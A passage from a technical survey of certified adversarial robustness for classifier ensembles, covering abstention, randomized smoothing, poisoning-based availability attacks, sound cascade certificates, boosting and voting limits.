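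| Return the label of a certified quorum, otherwise the plurality label | No | Plurality labels have no certificates and can change. |
| Return the label of a certified quorum, otherwise ⊥ | Yes, with certificates at radius ε/2 | Two majorities share a member. |

The third row shows that agreement alone is no substitute for certificates, even if the vote is unanimous.

An ensemble can also abstain less often, returning ⊥ only where no label quorum forms. Because ⊥ only replaces the fallback label, the strict guarantee still holds for labels with certificate 1 if the members have certificates at the full radius ε. Majority labels with certificate 0 have no guarantee, so the receiving system still has to read the certificate.

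### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

A classifier that abstains on suspicious inputs is a detector of adversarial examples. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that detecting adversarial examples within a given radius is as hard as classifying them correctly within half that radius, if computing time doesn't matter.

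In his definition, a detector succeeds on a test input x at radius ε if it gives x the right label and gives every input within ε of x either the right label or ⊥. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that never abstains and is robust at ε/2. The classifier takes an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and returns the label if there is one.
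2. If the detector abstains, it searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that does receive a label, and returns that label.
3. If no such input exists, it returns a random label.

Suppose the detector succeeds on x, and x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. The search will find an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and has a label. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is right. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

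He also proves the converse, by turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for attacks at ε. The detector abstains if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of the input. The proof uses the midpoint between the original and the altered input, which always exists for norm balls. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but it fails where midpoints don't exist. If distance is the number of changed words, for example, no other text is within a distance of one half, so every classifier's label is constant there. The detector would never abstain, and changing one word could still fool it.

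The two constructions require very different amounts of computation. To build a classifier from a detector, a program must search a ball for an input that receives a label, which is an intractable optimization problem for an ordinary neural network. Building a detector from a classifier also requires a search, but Tramèr notes that a certifier can replace it if some unnecessary abstentions are acceptable. "Certified quorum or abstain" uses certifiers this way for an ensemble, and takes no longer than running the members and their certifiers.

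Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One was that a CIFAR-10 detector had 75% robust accuracy against 2-norm attacks of size 2.9. If this were true, the search would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. He examined 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers better than any known at the time. Later attacks broke many of these detectors.

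This is strong evidence against the claims but doesn't refute them, because the implied classifiers would be extremely slow, and perhaps slow classifiers can be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this, since current methods seem to lack data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra training data.

The argument is weaker for certified accuracy, where unlimited time clearly helps, because a program could certify any robust classifier by checking every point of the ball. The published results still fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% certified accuracy at max-norm radius 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Abstention doubles the radius by weakening the guarantee, so there is little reason to expect it to make an ensemble more robust than its certificates already do.

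### Abstaining because the vote is too close

Randomized smoothing abstains when the vote is too close to settle the smoothed classifier's label, because a program can only estimate that label from a limited number of noisy copies of the input.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, apply this to a vote among randomly altered networks. For each vote, they add Gaussian noise both to the image and to the network's weights. Their procedure has four steps:

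1. It collects 100 votes and picks the most common label as the candidate.
2. It collects a fresh set of votes, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 100,000 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and counts those for the candidate.
3. From this count, it computes a lower bound on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, it computes a certified radius from it. Otherwise it abstains.

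The fresh votes matter because the candidate may have led the first 100 by luck. If "cat" gets 5,200 of 10,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.505 and the procedure certifies "cat" with a small radius. With 5,100 votes, the bound is about 0.495 and the procedure abstains, even though "cat" has a majority. Certification requires about 5,155 votes. With 100,000 votes, 51% would be enough, so drawing more votes can turn an abstention into a certified label.

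The method's formula for the radius seems more conservative than necessary. If "cat" gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes, the lower bound on its probability is about 0.890. With σ = 0.25, the method's formula gives a radius of 0.24, while the standard smoothing formula gives 0.31. The standard formula should be valid here too, since it allows the base classifier to be random.

By the half-radius argument (derived here), the relaxed guarantee needs a certified radius of only ε/2. With standard smoothing, σ = 0.25 and ε = 36/255, this requires a lower bound of 61.1%, or about 6,260 of 10,000 votes, while a strict certificate requires 71.4%, or about 7,280 votes. A lower bound just above one half gives a radius of almost zero, so the resulting relaxed guarantee isn't useful. Each certificate can be wrong with probability 0.1%, so the guarantee for a pair of inputs can fail with probability up to 0.2%.

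The relaxed guarantee also suits smoothed members better than the strict one, by another argument derived here. Suppose a smoothed member certifies "cat" at x with a radius of exactly ε. At the edge of the ball, the probability of "cat" may be barely above one half, and a program with any fixed number of votes may abstain there or pick the wrong candidate. The strict guarantee therefore holds for the ideal smoothed classifier but not for the program's answers, and a strict voting rule that needs the members' labels at x′ may find some missing. "Certified quorum or abstain" relies only on the certificates at the two queried inputs and the ideal labels at the midpoint, so a missing label can cause an abstention but not a second label.

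### Staying consistent when the models are retrained

Ensembles can also abstain to avoid predictions that depend on chance in training. Two networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights may be equally accurate but disagree about a particular patient or loan applicant. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) train several such networks and apply a statistical test to their votes. If the leading label isn't far enough ahead, the ensemble abstains.

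A two-sided binomial test at the 5% level, for example, checks whether a fair coin could easily have produced the split between the two leading labels. If all votes go to two labels, ten networks must split at least nine to one for the ensemble to return a label, and twenty must split at least fifteen to five. The probability that the ensemble returns a label other than the one most networks trained this way would return is then at most 5%. If someone retrains the whole ensemble, the old and new versions return two different labels for the same input with probability at most 10%, since at least one of them must have made this error.

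On several benchmark datasets, Black and colleagues found no inputs with inconsistent labels, with abstention rates as low as 1.5%.

Like the relaxed guarantee, this one allows a label to disappear but not to change. However, it compares two ensembles at the same input, whereas robustness compares the same ensemble at two inputs. If all twenty networks return "cat" at x and "dog" at a nearby x′, both answers pass the test and retraining would probably reproduce them, so the ensemble is consistent but not robust. Conversely, a certified label may depend on the random starting weights, so a retrained ensemble may certify a different label for the same input.

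### Counting abstentions

Evaluating an ensemble that may abstain requires at least two figures. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a label, and answered accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. Their product is the share of all inputs that are labeled correctly, which is clean accuracy if abstentions count as errors. Answered accuracy alone can be misleadingly high because the ensemble answers only easy inputs.

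The invented example of 100 test inputs, used earlier to compare fallback labels, shows the difference.

| When the ensemble abstains | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a certified quorum | 60% | 96.7% | 58 | 2 |
| Without a label quorum | 85% | 91.8% | 78 | 7 |
| Never (plurality fallback) | 100% | 85.0% | 85 | 15 |

Which row is best depends on the penalty for an abstention. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong label and c for an abstention. The three policies then have total penalties of 2 + 40c, 7 + 15c and 15. The first total is lowest if c is below 0.2, the second if c is between 0.2 and about 0.53, and the third if c is higher. A hospital's ensemble should abstain often if it can easily pass scans to a radiologist, while a system that must act at once may be better off guessing.

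Published figures often don't show the coverage. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, Leino and colleagues report 77.0% clean accuracy, measured without abstention, and 58.4% certified accuracy. So the abstaining network labels 58.4% of images correctly and abstains on 18.6% that it would have labelled correctly. It would mislabel the other 23.0% if it couldn't abstain, and it may certify some of those wrong labels. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from 58.4% to 81.4%, and accuracy on the answered images anywhere from 100% down to 71.7%. During training, ⊥ is never the correct answer, which pushes the network towards labels that it can certify.

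Whether an experiment should allow abstention depends on what it measures. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles abstention in two ways. The paper uses certificates to protect privacy. If every input in a ball gets the same label, someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of those inputs produced it.

In the certified experiment, a smoothed classifier predicts which people in a medical insurance dataset are at high risk. An input without a certificate has no valid radius, so the paper reports it as an abstention. As the noise σ rises from 0.1 to 1.0, the abstention rate rises from 0.09% to 8.12% with 1,000 noisy copies per input, and from 0.03% to 3.63% with 5,000. Using more copies takes more computation but reduces abstention, as in the vote counts above.

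In the attack experiments, the smoothed classifier always returns its most common label, without checking whether it could certify it. This is a sensible precaution. If the classifier could abstain, an attack might fail only because it received no answers, and the experiment would not show whether the smoothed labels themselves hide anything. One attack tries to reconstruct a typical face for each person the classifier recognizes by altering an artificial image and watching how the label changes. Its success rate falls from 73% to 4% with σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, but that result is for a classifier that always answers and issues no certificates.

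A visible ⊥ can itself breach privacy (derived here). Suppose a certified input receives "high risk" and a neighbour in its ball receives ⊥. An observer can then tell the two apart, even though the ideal smoothed label is the same for both. This kind of privacy therefore requires the strict guarantee, including constant abstention behaviour across the ball, rather than the relaxed one.

### An attacker can force abstention

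The relaxed guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from making the ensemble abstain. Tramèr's robust accuracy doesn't measure this attack either, because it counts abstention as an error on an unaltered input but as a success on an altered one. A detector that classifies every test image correctly and abstains on everything else would get a perfect score, even though an attacker could make it abstain by slightly changing one pixel.

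Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2023) made this objection in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*. When a certified system abstains, something else has to take over, often a human operator or a slower program. An attacker who can cause abstention at will can overload this backup or leave the system without an answer. Some inputs and perturbations cause abstention anyway, but the attacker can do far more by tampering with the training data. The attacker adds images that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern, so that the trained network loses its certificate whenever the trigger appears. When 1% of the training images carried the trigger, it made the network abstain on up to 100% of inputs. The attacks worked on several datasets, network architectures and certifiers. Lorenz and colleagues also tested existing defences, found them insufficient and called for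 new ones specific to this threat.

An ensemble is harder to force into abstaining than a single network only if more members certify the winning label than the vote requires. If three of five certified votes are required, an attacker has to remove three certificates when all five members certify "cat", but only one when exactly three do. Training the members on separate sets of images, as in Levine and Feizi's method, limits how many members a single poisoned image can affect. But an attacker who can poison 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has 500 poisoned images, enough to put ten in each training set of a 50-member ensemble.

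Lipschitz members allow a guarantee, derived here, that small perturbations of the input cannot force the ensemble to abstain. Moving the input by a distance δ shrinks a member's margin by at most √2·Lδ, so its certified radius shrinks by at most δ. Suppose more than half of the members return "cat" at x with a certified radius of at least 3ε/2. At any x′ within ε of x, each of them still has a certified radius of at least ε/2, so the ensemble still returns "cat". This guarantee requires a certified radius three times as large as the relaxed guarantee does.

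LipNeXt's certified accuracies show what each kind of protection would cost against attacks of size 72/255.

| Protection for a correctly labelled image | Certified radius needed | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| An abstaining classifier never returns another label | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| A classifier that always answers keeps the label | 72/255 | 68.6% |
| An abstaining classifier keeps the label and never abstains | 108/255 | 55.8% |

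Abstention therefore protects 13.1 percentage points more images against wrong labels, but 12.8 points fewer against the loss of the right answer. An ensemble that abstains only when it lacks a label quorum avoids that loss. Where it has a certified quorum at the full radius, an attacker can remove its certificates, but no perturbation in the ball can change its label or make it abstain.

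## How can a cascade be made sound?

A cascade is unsound because its label depends on the members' certificates, which they may issue at some inputs in the perturbation ball but not at others. To fix this, one can make the cascade's own certificate stricter, require the members' certificates to hold at a larger radius, or certify the choice of member.

### A stricter certificate for the same labels

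Suppose the cascade keeps its labels and changes only its certification rule. If the rule uses only the members' answers at x, at the single radius ε, it can safely certify a label y exactly when all members return y and the last member certifies it. The proof, derived here, uses the earlier table of possible answers.

This unanimity certificate is sound. At any point x′ in the ball around x, no member can certify a label other than y, because every member returned y at x. So if some member has a certificate at x′, the cascade returns y. If none does, the cascade returns the last member's label, which is still y because that member certified y at x.

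Nothing looser is safe. Say the cascade returns "cat" at x:

- If some member returns "dog" at x, it may certify "dog" at x′ while all the others have lost their certificates. The cascade then returns "dog".
- If all members return "cat" but the last has no certificate, the last may return ("dog", 0) at x′ while the others return ("cat", 0). The cascade again returns "dog".

Some set of sound members produces each of these changes, so a query-access rule has to return 0 in both cases.

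The last member alone certifies every input that the unanimity certificate covers, and usually many more, so adding earlier members can only reduce the number of certificates. In cascades where each member is trained on the inputs left over from earlier ones, the last member is also trained on the fewest ordinary images. Putting the best member last raises the maximum number of certificates, but any other member can still prevent a certificate by disagreeing.

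The veto can greatly reduce coverage. In one of the MNIST cascades, an equal vote of the six members labels 61.68% of digits correctly. The vote is right whenever all six members are right, so the unanimity certificate could cover at most 61.68% of digits with the right label. The best member alone certifies 95.54%.

If the cascade abstains when no member certifies, as in the pseudocode of Wong and colleagues, the last member's certificate is unnecessary. When all members of such a cascade return "cat" at x, an attacker may be able to force an abstention but cannot obtain another label. Abstaining does not remove the veto, however.

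### Certificates at twice the radius

The cascade can certify more inputs if each member also reports whether it has a certificate at radius 2ε. The certificates at ε still determine the label. The cascade certifies y at x if some member k certifies y at 2ε and every earlier member returns y, with or without a certificate.

This rule, derived here, needs sound members and one extra premise about the certifier:

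if a member has a certificate at x for radius 2ε, it has one at x′ for radius ε, for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Given the premise, the proof is short:

1. At any x′ in the ball around x, member k still returns y and has a certificate at ε. The cascade therefore stops at member k or earlier.
2. If it stops at an earlier member, that member's label is constant within ε of x′. This includes x, where the member returned y.
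3. The cascade therefore returns y at x′ in either case.

Members after k can return anything, because the cascade never reaches them for any input in the ball. In the opening example, A returns "cat" while B and C return "dog". If A certifies "cat" at 2ε, the cascade can certify "cat" too, even though A is outvoted.

The two classifiers on the number line show the difference between the rules. The first switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0 and the second at 2. Both have perfect certifiers, and ε = 1.

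| Certificate | Inputs without a certificate | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Original cascade | None | From 0 up to 2 |
| Unanimity | From 0 up to 3 | None |
| Two radii | From 0 up to 2 | None |

The cascade's label changes at 1, so it isn't locally robust from 0 up to 2. The two-radius certificate is missing exactly there.

The rule can be combined with the unanimity certificate, so that meeting either condition certifies the cascade's label. No rule that keeps the cascade's labels and uses only the members' answers at the two radii can certify more than this combination (derived here). Suppose neither condition holds, and let k be the first member with a certificate at 2ε. If an earlier member disagrees with the cascade's label, it may be the only earlier member with a certificate at some x′, and the cascade then returns that member's label. If all earlier members agree with the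 cascade's label, member k must disagree. The earlier members may all lose their certificates at some x′, and the cascade then returns k's label. If no member has a certificate at 2ε, the earlier proof applies.

#### When the extra premise holds

A perfect certifier always satisfies the premise, because the ball of radius ε around x′ lies inside the ball of radius 2ε around x, so a label that is constant on the larger ball is also constant on the smaller one. But a sound, incomplete certifier may fail to find the proof at x′.

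If interval bounds certify the large box around x, they also certify the small box around x′ that lies inside it. At each layer, the box computed from the small one stays inside the box computed from the large one. So if the interval for "cat" lies above all the others for the large box, it also does for the small one.

Global Lipschitz bounds also satisfy the premise. The certified radius shrinks by at most the distance moved, so a radius of 2ε at x leaves at least ε at any x′ within ε of x. The program gets both certificates from one calculation of the radius, while interval bounds require a second pass.

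Other relaxations may violate the premise if they adapt to the box. A common one bounds each ReLU unit, max(z, 0), from below by the line z if the interval for z extends further above zero than below, and by the line 0 otherwise. Suppose the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by max(z, 0) − z + 0.2, where z is the only input and ε = 1. "Cat" always wins by at least 0.2.

- At x = 0.5 with radius 2, the interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5. The lower line is z, the two z terms cancel, and the bound on the lead is 0.2. The certificate is 1.
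- At x′ = −0.5 with radius 1, the interval runs from −1.5 to 0.5. The lower line is 0, and the bound on the lead is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The certificate is 0.

A member can have a certificate for the large box but not for a smaller one inside it. At x′, the cascade would then move on to the next member, which may return "dog". A complete verifier with a time limit can cause the same failure by timing out at x′. Randomized smoothing satisfies the premise when the probabilities are exact, but the program estimates them from noisy copies, so it may miss a certificate at x′ when the radius there barely reaches ε.

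This argument also covers word replacements, unlike the half-radius argument for abstaining ensembles. If the attacker can replace one word of a text, the members need certificates against two replacements.

#### The price of the larger radius

A cascade that must certify at a radius of 36/255 in the 2-norm could use the larger LipNeXt model of Hu and colleagues as its first member. Alone, the model has 81.7% certified accuracy at that radius. In the cascade, its certificates count only if they hold at 72/255, where its certified accuracy is 68.6%. The later members must therefore add 13.1 percentage points just to match the single model.

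Later members can help only on images that the first model labels correctly, since a later member's certificate requires every earlier member to agree. The first model has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and it labels 24.1% of all images correctly but fails to certify them at 72/255. The later members would have to certify more than half of these images at that radius, although the first model is already a strong network.

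### Boosting with the doubled ball

Doubling the radius is also the basis of a theorem about training cascades. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) starts from a training method whose networks are accurate on ordinary images but robust on only a small share of them, such as 10%. It proves that repeated training can turn these "barely robust" networks into a cascade that is robust on 90% of images or more.

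The theorem covers any set of permitted changes. For norm balls, each member h answers a query z as follows:

- If h returns the same label y at every point within ε of z, the member returns y.
- Otherwise it abstains.

This is a certified classifier with a perfect certifier, except that ⊥ replaces uncertified labels. The cascade returns the first answer that isn't ⊥.

The proof depends on a two-part lemma, in which x is the original image and z is any altered version within ε of it.

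1. If h is locally robust at x with radius 2ε, the member returns h(x) at every such z and never abstains.
2. Whether or not h is robust at x, the member returns either h(x) or ⊥ at z.

The first part holds because the ball of radius ε around z lies inside the ball of radius 2ε around x. The second holds because x lies in the ball around z, so a label that is constant on that ball must be h(x). An attacker who starts from x can therefore make a member abstain but can't make it return any label other than h(x).

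#### Training and the error bound

The first member trains on ordinary examples. Each later member trains on examples for which no earlier member is robust at 2ε, which means an attacker could force any one of the earlier members to abstain. The algorithm finds these examples by drawing new ones and discarding any for which an earlier member is robust at 2ε. It stops early if the examples it needs become too rare to matter.

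Each member has to be robust at 2ε on at least a share β of the distribution it trains on, and its clean error there must be at most e. After T rounds, the share of images on which no member is robust is at most (1 − β)^T. The robust error is the probability that an attacker can alter a random image, within ε, so that the cascade fails to return the right label. Blum and colleagues show that

robust error ≤ e/β + (1 − β)^T.

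The last term covers images on which no member is robust. For any other image x, let t be the first member that is robust at x. Member t never abstains on an altered version of x, so only members 1 to t can answer. By the lemma, each can return a wrong label only if it mislabels x itself. Each trained on a region that includes x, and the region for round s has a share of at most (1 − β)^(s−1). The total probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most e(1 + (1 − β) + (1 − β)² + …) = e/β.

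The algorithm reaches a given target error if it runs ln(2/target)/β rounds and each member's error is at most β × target/2. With β = 0.1 and a target of 0.1, this means about 30 rounds (ln(20)/0.1) and a member error of at most 0.005. The error bound is then 0.005/0.1 + 0.9³⁰ = 0.05 + 0.042, or about 9.2%. The algorithm may need up to 1,200 times as many examples as one member does, mostly because it discards so many.

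The 0.5% error requirement is hard to meet because it applies to each new training region, and later regions contain the images that earlier members handled worst. LipNeXt has a clean error of 7.3% on CIFAR-10. If all its errors fall among the images it can't certify at 72/255, its error rate on those images is at least 23%. A network trained on them might do better, but reaching 0.5% would take a very large improvement.

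A refinement with two layers of boosting relaxes the requirement. The first layer builds cascades with a robust error of at most one third, and a standard boosting algorithm then combines these cascades into an accurate classifier. The members' error can then be as high as β/6, or 1.7% in the example, however low the target error of the final classifier. Blum and colleagues leave open whether the permitted error has to depend on β. The main theorem also assumes that the true label never changes within ε of an image.

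#### Why the counterexample doesn't refute the theorem

Mangal and colleagues group this cascade with that of Wong and colleagues, and state that the certification mechanism of cascading ensembles is unsound. But the theorem bounds a probability over random images. The cascade does not certify individual images, so it cannot issue a false certificate for one.

This cascade can still change its answer as in the counterexample, where the first member abstains at x and the second returns "cat", but the first returns "dog" at x′. By the lemma, the first member's label for x is "dog" and the second's is "cat", so at least one of them mislabels the unaltered image. If the true label is "cat", the first member overrides the right answer at x′ only because it was already wrong about x. The term e/β covers this case.

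The two-radius certificate can provide the missing guarantee for individual images. With it, the theorem also gives a lower bound on certified accuracy (derived here). Suppose member t is the first that is robust at 2ε for x, and members 1 to t all label x correctly. Then member t certifies the correct label at 2ε and every earlier member agrees, so the cascade can certify that label. These conditions fail with probability at most e/β + (1 − β)^T, by the same calculation as before. In the example with 30 rounds, certified accuracy is therefore at least 90.8% with perfect certifiers.

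The doubled radius also explains why such a cascade should avoid the collapse seen on MNIST. If the first member is robust at 2ε for an unaltered digit, it answers for every altered version of that digit, so the later members' mistakes on it don't affect the cascade's output.

#### Is the doubled radius necessary?

Blum and colleagues prove that robustness at radius ε isn't enough. They construct a learning problem in which a method gets every clean label right and is robust at ε on half the data, yet no method can bring the robust error below one half. If a method is robust at ε on more than half the data, ordinary boosting works, so robustness over the doubled ball matters when β is one half or less.

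They also prove a converse for two classes. Any method with robust error η < 1/4 at radius ε can be turned into one that is robust at radius 2ε on a share (1 − η)/2 of the data, with clean error at most 2η. The construction chooses one label and extends the region where the classifier returns it robustly, so the new classifier is constant on larger balls there. With η = 0.1, the new method is robust on 45% of the data and has a clean error of up to 20%. Its robustness comes from favouring one class, which is enough for the equivalence but of little use in a single classifier.

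The experiments are small. Blum and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which the distance from an input to the decision boundary is easy to compute exactly. They tested on MNIST, reduced to a two-class problem of odd against even digits, and on make-moons, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents.

| Data and 2-norm radius | Single classifier, robust accuracy | Cascade after two rounds |
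|---|---|---|
| Make-moons, 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The gain of 22 points in the last row is large, but a single linear classifier is a weak baseline for telling odd digits from even ones. For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest training one to be robust at 2ε, training the next on the examples where the first isn't robust, and repeating. They say it remains to be tested whether each new network makes enough progress on the remaining examples. Selecting those examples also requires an efficient certifier.

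### Certifying the choice of network

A cascade uses certificates to choose which member answers, but nothing certifies that the choice is constant in the ball. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine an accurate network that has no certificates with a smaller certified one. A selection mechanism chooses between them for each input. The architecture is called ACE, and its formula is

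F_ACE(x) = F_Select(x) · F_Certify(x) + (1 − F_Select(x)) · F_Core(x).

The selector F_Select(x) returns 1 if the certified network should answer and 0 if the accurate "core" network should. The ensemble can certify its label at x if the selector returns 1 throughout the ball around x and the certified network's label is constant there, because the same network then gives the same label at every point in the ball.

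ACE can be seen as a query-access rule in which the selector is an additional member (derived here). The selector's labels are the names of the other members, and like them it returns a certificate. If it certifies "use member k" and member k certifies y, the ensemble can return (y, 1). This works for any number of members. The ensemble can also certify y if every member that the selector might choose certifies y, since the choice then makes no difference.

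The selector can be a separate network trained to predict which inputs the certified network should handle. Alternatively, it can use the entropy of the certified network's output, which is low when nearly all the probability goes to one label. The certified network answers if the entropy is below a threshold. For a certificate, the certifier must bound the entropy over the whole ball, because it may be below the threshold at x but above it at x′.

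The published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, from a research group at ETH Zurich, supports both kinds of selector. It computes certificates with interval bounds or with zonotopes, shapes that follow the network's outputs more closely than boxes do. By default, the program also tries to certify the core network's label when the selector reliably chooses that network. The instructions recommend turning this off because it usually fails, as the core networks are large and not trained for certification.

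On CIFAR-10, at a max-norm radius of 2/255, ACE, by Müller and colleagues, reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Other certified defences at the time lost much more clean accuracy for a similar certified accuracy. At the same radius, the 2026 student network by Melis and colleagues has about 11 points less clean accuracy than ACE but almost 38 points more certified accuracy.

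#### The same idea with randomized smoothing

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, adapt ACE to larger networks by smoothing both the selector and the certified network. The result is called ACES:

F_ACES(x) = F̄_Select(x) · F̄_Certify(x) + (1 − F̄_Select(x)) · F_Core(x),

where a bar marks a smoothed classifier. The program estimates the selector's choice from noisy copies of the image and proceeds as follows:

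1. If the selector clearly chooses the certified network, the program returns that network's smoothed label. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the network's.
2. If the selector clearly chooses the core network, the program returns the core network's label without a certificate.
3. If the selector's vote is too close, the program returns the label on which both networks agree. If they disagree, it abstains.

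For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and the lower bounds on the winning probabilities are 0.99 for the selector and 0.95 for the network's label. The selector's radius is then 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 and the network's is 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. The ensemble's certified radius is 0.82, because the network's label might change beyond that distance. Either estimate could be wrong, so each gets half of the permitted error probability.

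For deterministic certificates, a separate selection network works much better than entropy, but Horváth and colleagues found entropy more effective than a selection network with smoothing. Entropy also makes the threshold easy to change, since the program can reuse the networks' outputs. The table shows the effect on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The certified network is a ResNet50 and the core network is the more accurate EfficientNet-B7. The last column gives the share of images for which the selector's choice of the certified network is guaranteed within a 2-norm radius of 1.0.

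| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Certified choice at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.0% | 97.4% |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100.0% |

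At a threshold of 0.1, the ensemble keeps two thirds of the certified network's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and gains 22.8 points of clean accuracy. The selector also avoids many images that the certified network would mislabel. At most 31.8% of images can get a certificate at radius 1.0, and 28.2% get one with the correct label, so at least 88% of these certificates have the correct label.

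All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 test images. The standard error of the 28.2% figure would then be about two points, too small to affect the comparison between a threshold of 0.1 and either extreme. Horváth and colleagues found that ACES also gave better combinations of clean accuracy and average certified radius on CIFAR-10 than individual smoothed networks, even when all its components had the same architecture.

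No row shows a higher certified accuracy than the certified network alone, and none can unless the core network also has certificates. ACE and ACES therefore recover clean accuracy that certified training loses, whereas Wong and colleagues built their cascades to certify more images. An ensemble with several certified networks behind a certified selector could in principle also certify more images, but the selector would have to choose a network that can certify the image, and choose the same one throughout the ball.

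## Do voting ensembles certify more inputs than their best member, and at what cost in clean accuracy?

In principle, a voting ensemble can certify many more inputs than any of its members. Mangal and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which members A, B and C each certify the correct label on 50 of 100 test inputs.

| Inputs | A | B | C | Correct certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
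| 1–25 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 26–50 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 51–75 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 76–100 | No | No | No | 0 |

Each of the first 75 inputs is certified by two of the three members, so the majority rule certifies it too. The ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%, although each member's is 50%.

### The most that a vote can certify

Three members at 50% cannot do better than this under the majority rule, by an argument derived here. Let N be odd, and let a₁, …, a_N be the members' certified accuracies. On k test inputs, the members have k(a₁ + … + a_N) correct certificates between them. The majority rule needs at least (N + 1)/2 of these for every input that it certifies correctly, so

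certified accuracy of the vote ≤ 2(a₁ + … + a_N)/(N + 1).

If three members each certify 50% of inputs, their ensemble can certify at most 2 × 1.5/4 = 75%. The thought experiment reaches this ceiling because every certified input has exactly the two certificates it needs, so none are wasted on inputs with only one or on a redundant third. In general, the ceiling is 2N/(N + 1) times the members' average. That is 1.5 times the average for three members, 1.67 times for five, and always less than double.

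Most arrangements fall short of the ceiling. If three identical members each certify 50% of the inputs, the vote also certifies 50%. If three members each certify a different third of the inputs, the vote certifies nothing, although its ceiling is 50%. Three members that each certify 50 of 100 inputs must overlap, because they produce 150 certificates in total. In the worst case, all three certify the same 25 inputs and only one certifies each of the other 75, so the vote certifies 25%.

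Members whose successes are independent don't reach the ceiling either. If each certifies an input correctly with probability p, the probability that at least two of the three do is 3p² − 2p³, which is larger than p only if p is above one half. If independent members each certify 80% of inputs correctly, the vote certifies 89.6%, but if they each certify 40%, the vote certifies 35.2%. In the thought experiment, any two members share 25 inputs, as many as independent members would on average. But independent members would also have 12 or 13 inputs certified by all three, and because the vote needs only two certificates per input, this overlap would bring it down to 50%.

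A vote can't certify any single image at a larger radius than the best member for that image. The majority rule certifies a label up to the largest radius at which more than half of the members certify it. For an odd number of members, this is the median of their certified radii, where a member that returns another label counts as having radius zero (derived here). A vote can beat the best member over a whole test set only if different members do best on different images.

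### Networks trained on leftovers

Mangal and colleagues tested voting on the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained for their cascades. Each network in a cascade was trained on the images that earlier ones couldn't certify. The table gives some of the results for an equally weighted vote.

| Data and radius | Network | Members | Best member, certified | Vote, certified | Best member, clean | Vote, clean |
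|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small (exact training) | 6 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 98.96% | 61.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 3 | 58.02% | 26.95% | 88.84% | 65.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 4 | 52.65% | 18.07% | 67.70% | 48.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 3 | 16.04% | 5.18% | 19.01% | 21.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 (2-norm) | Residual | 4 | 51.65% | 22.74% | 60.70% | 46.71% |

In the first row, the vote certifies about one digit in 10,000. Certified accuracy fell in all 15 combinations of data, network and radius that Mangal and colleagues tried, and clean accuracy fell in all but one, the large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

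There is almost no overlap between the inputs that these networks certify. Usually only the first member certifies an ordinary digit, but the six-member vote needs certificates from four members.

### Networks trained independently

Mangal and colleagues also tested voting on their three-member ensembles, in which every network had trained on the full data. The last column below, calculated here, is the cascade's claimed certified accuracy minus the vote's. This difference is a lower limit on the share of images that exactly one member certifies correctly. The cascade's figure isn't a valid measure of robustness, but every image it counts has at least one correct certificate, while every image the vote counts has at least two.

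| Data and radius | Best member, certified | Vote, certified | Best member, clean | Vote, clean | Exactly one certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (exact training) | 95.61% | 95.56% | 99.02% | 99.16% | ≥ 1.5% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.94% | 94.46% | 98.79% | 98.78% | ≥ 1.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 55.24% | 85.23% | 85.02% | ≥ 10.9% |
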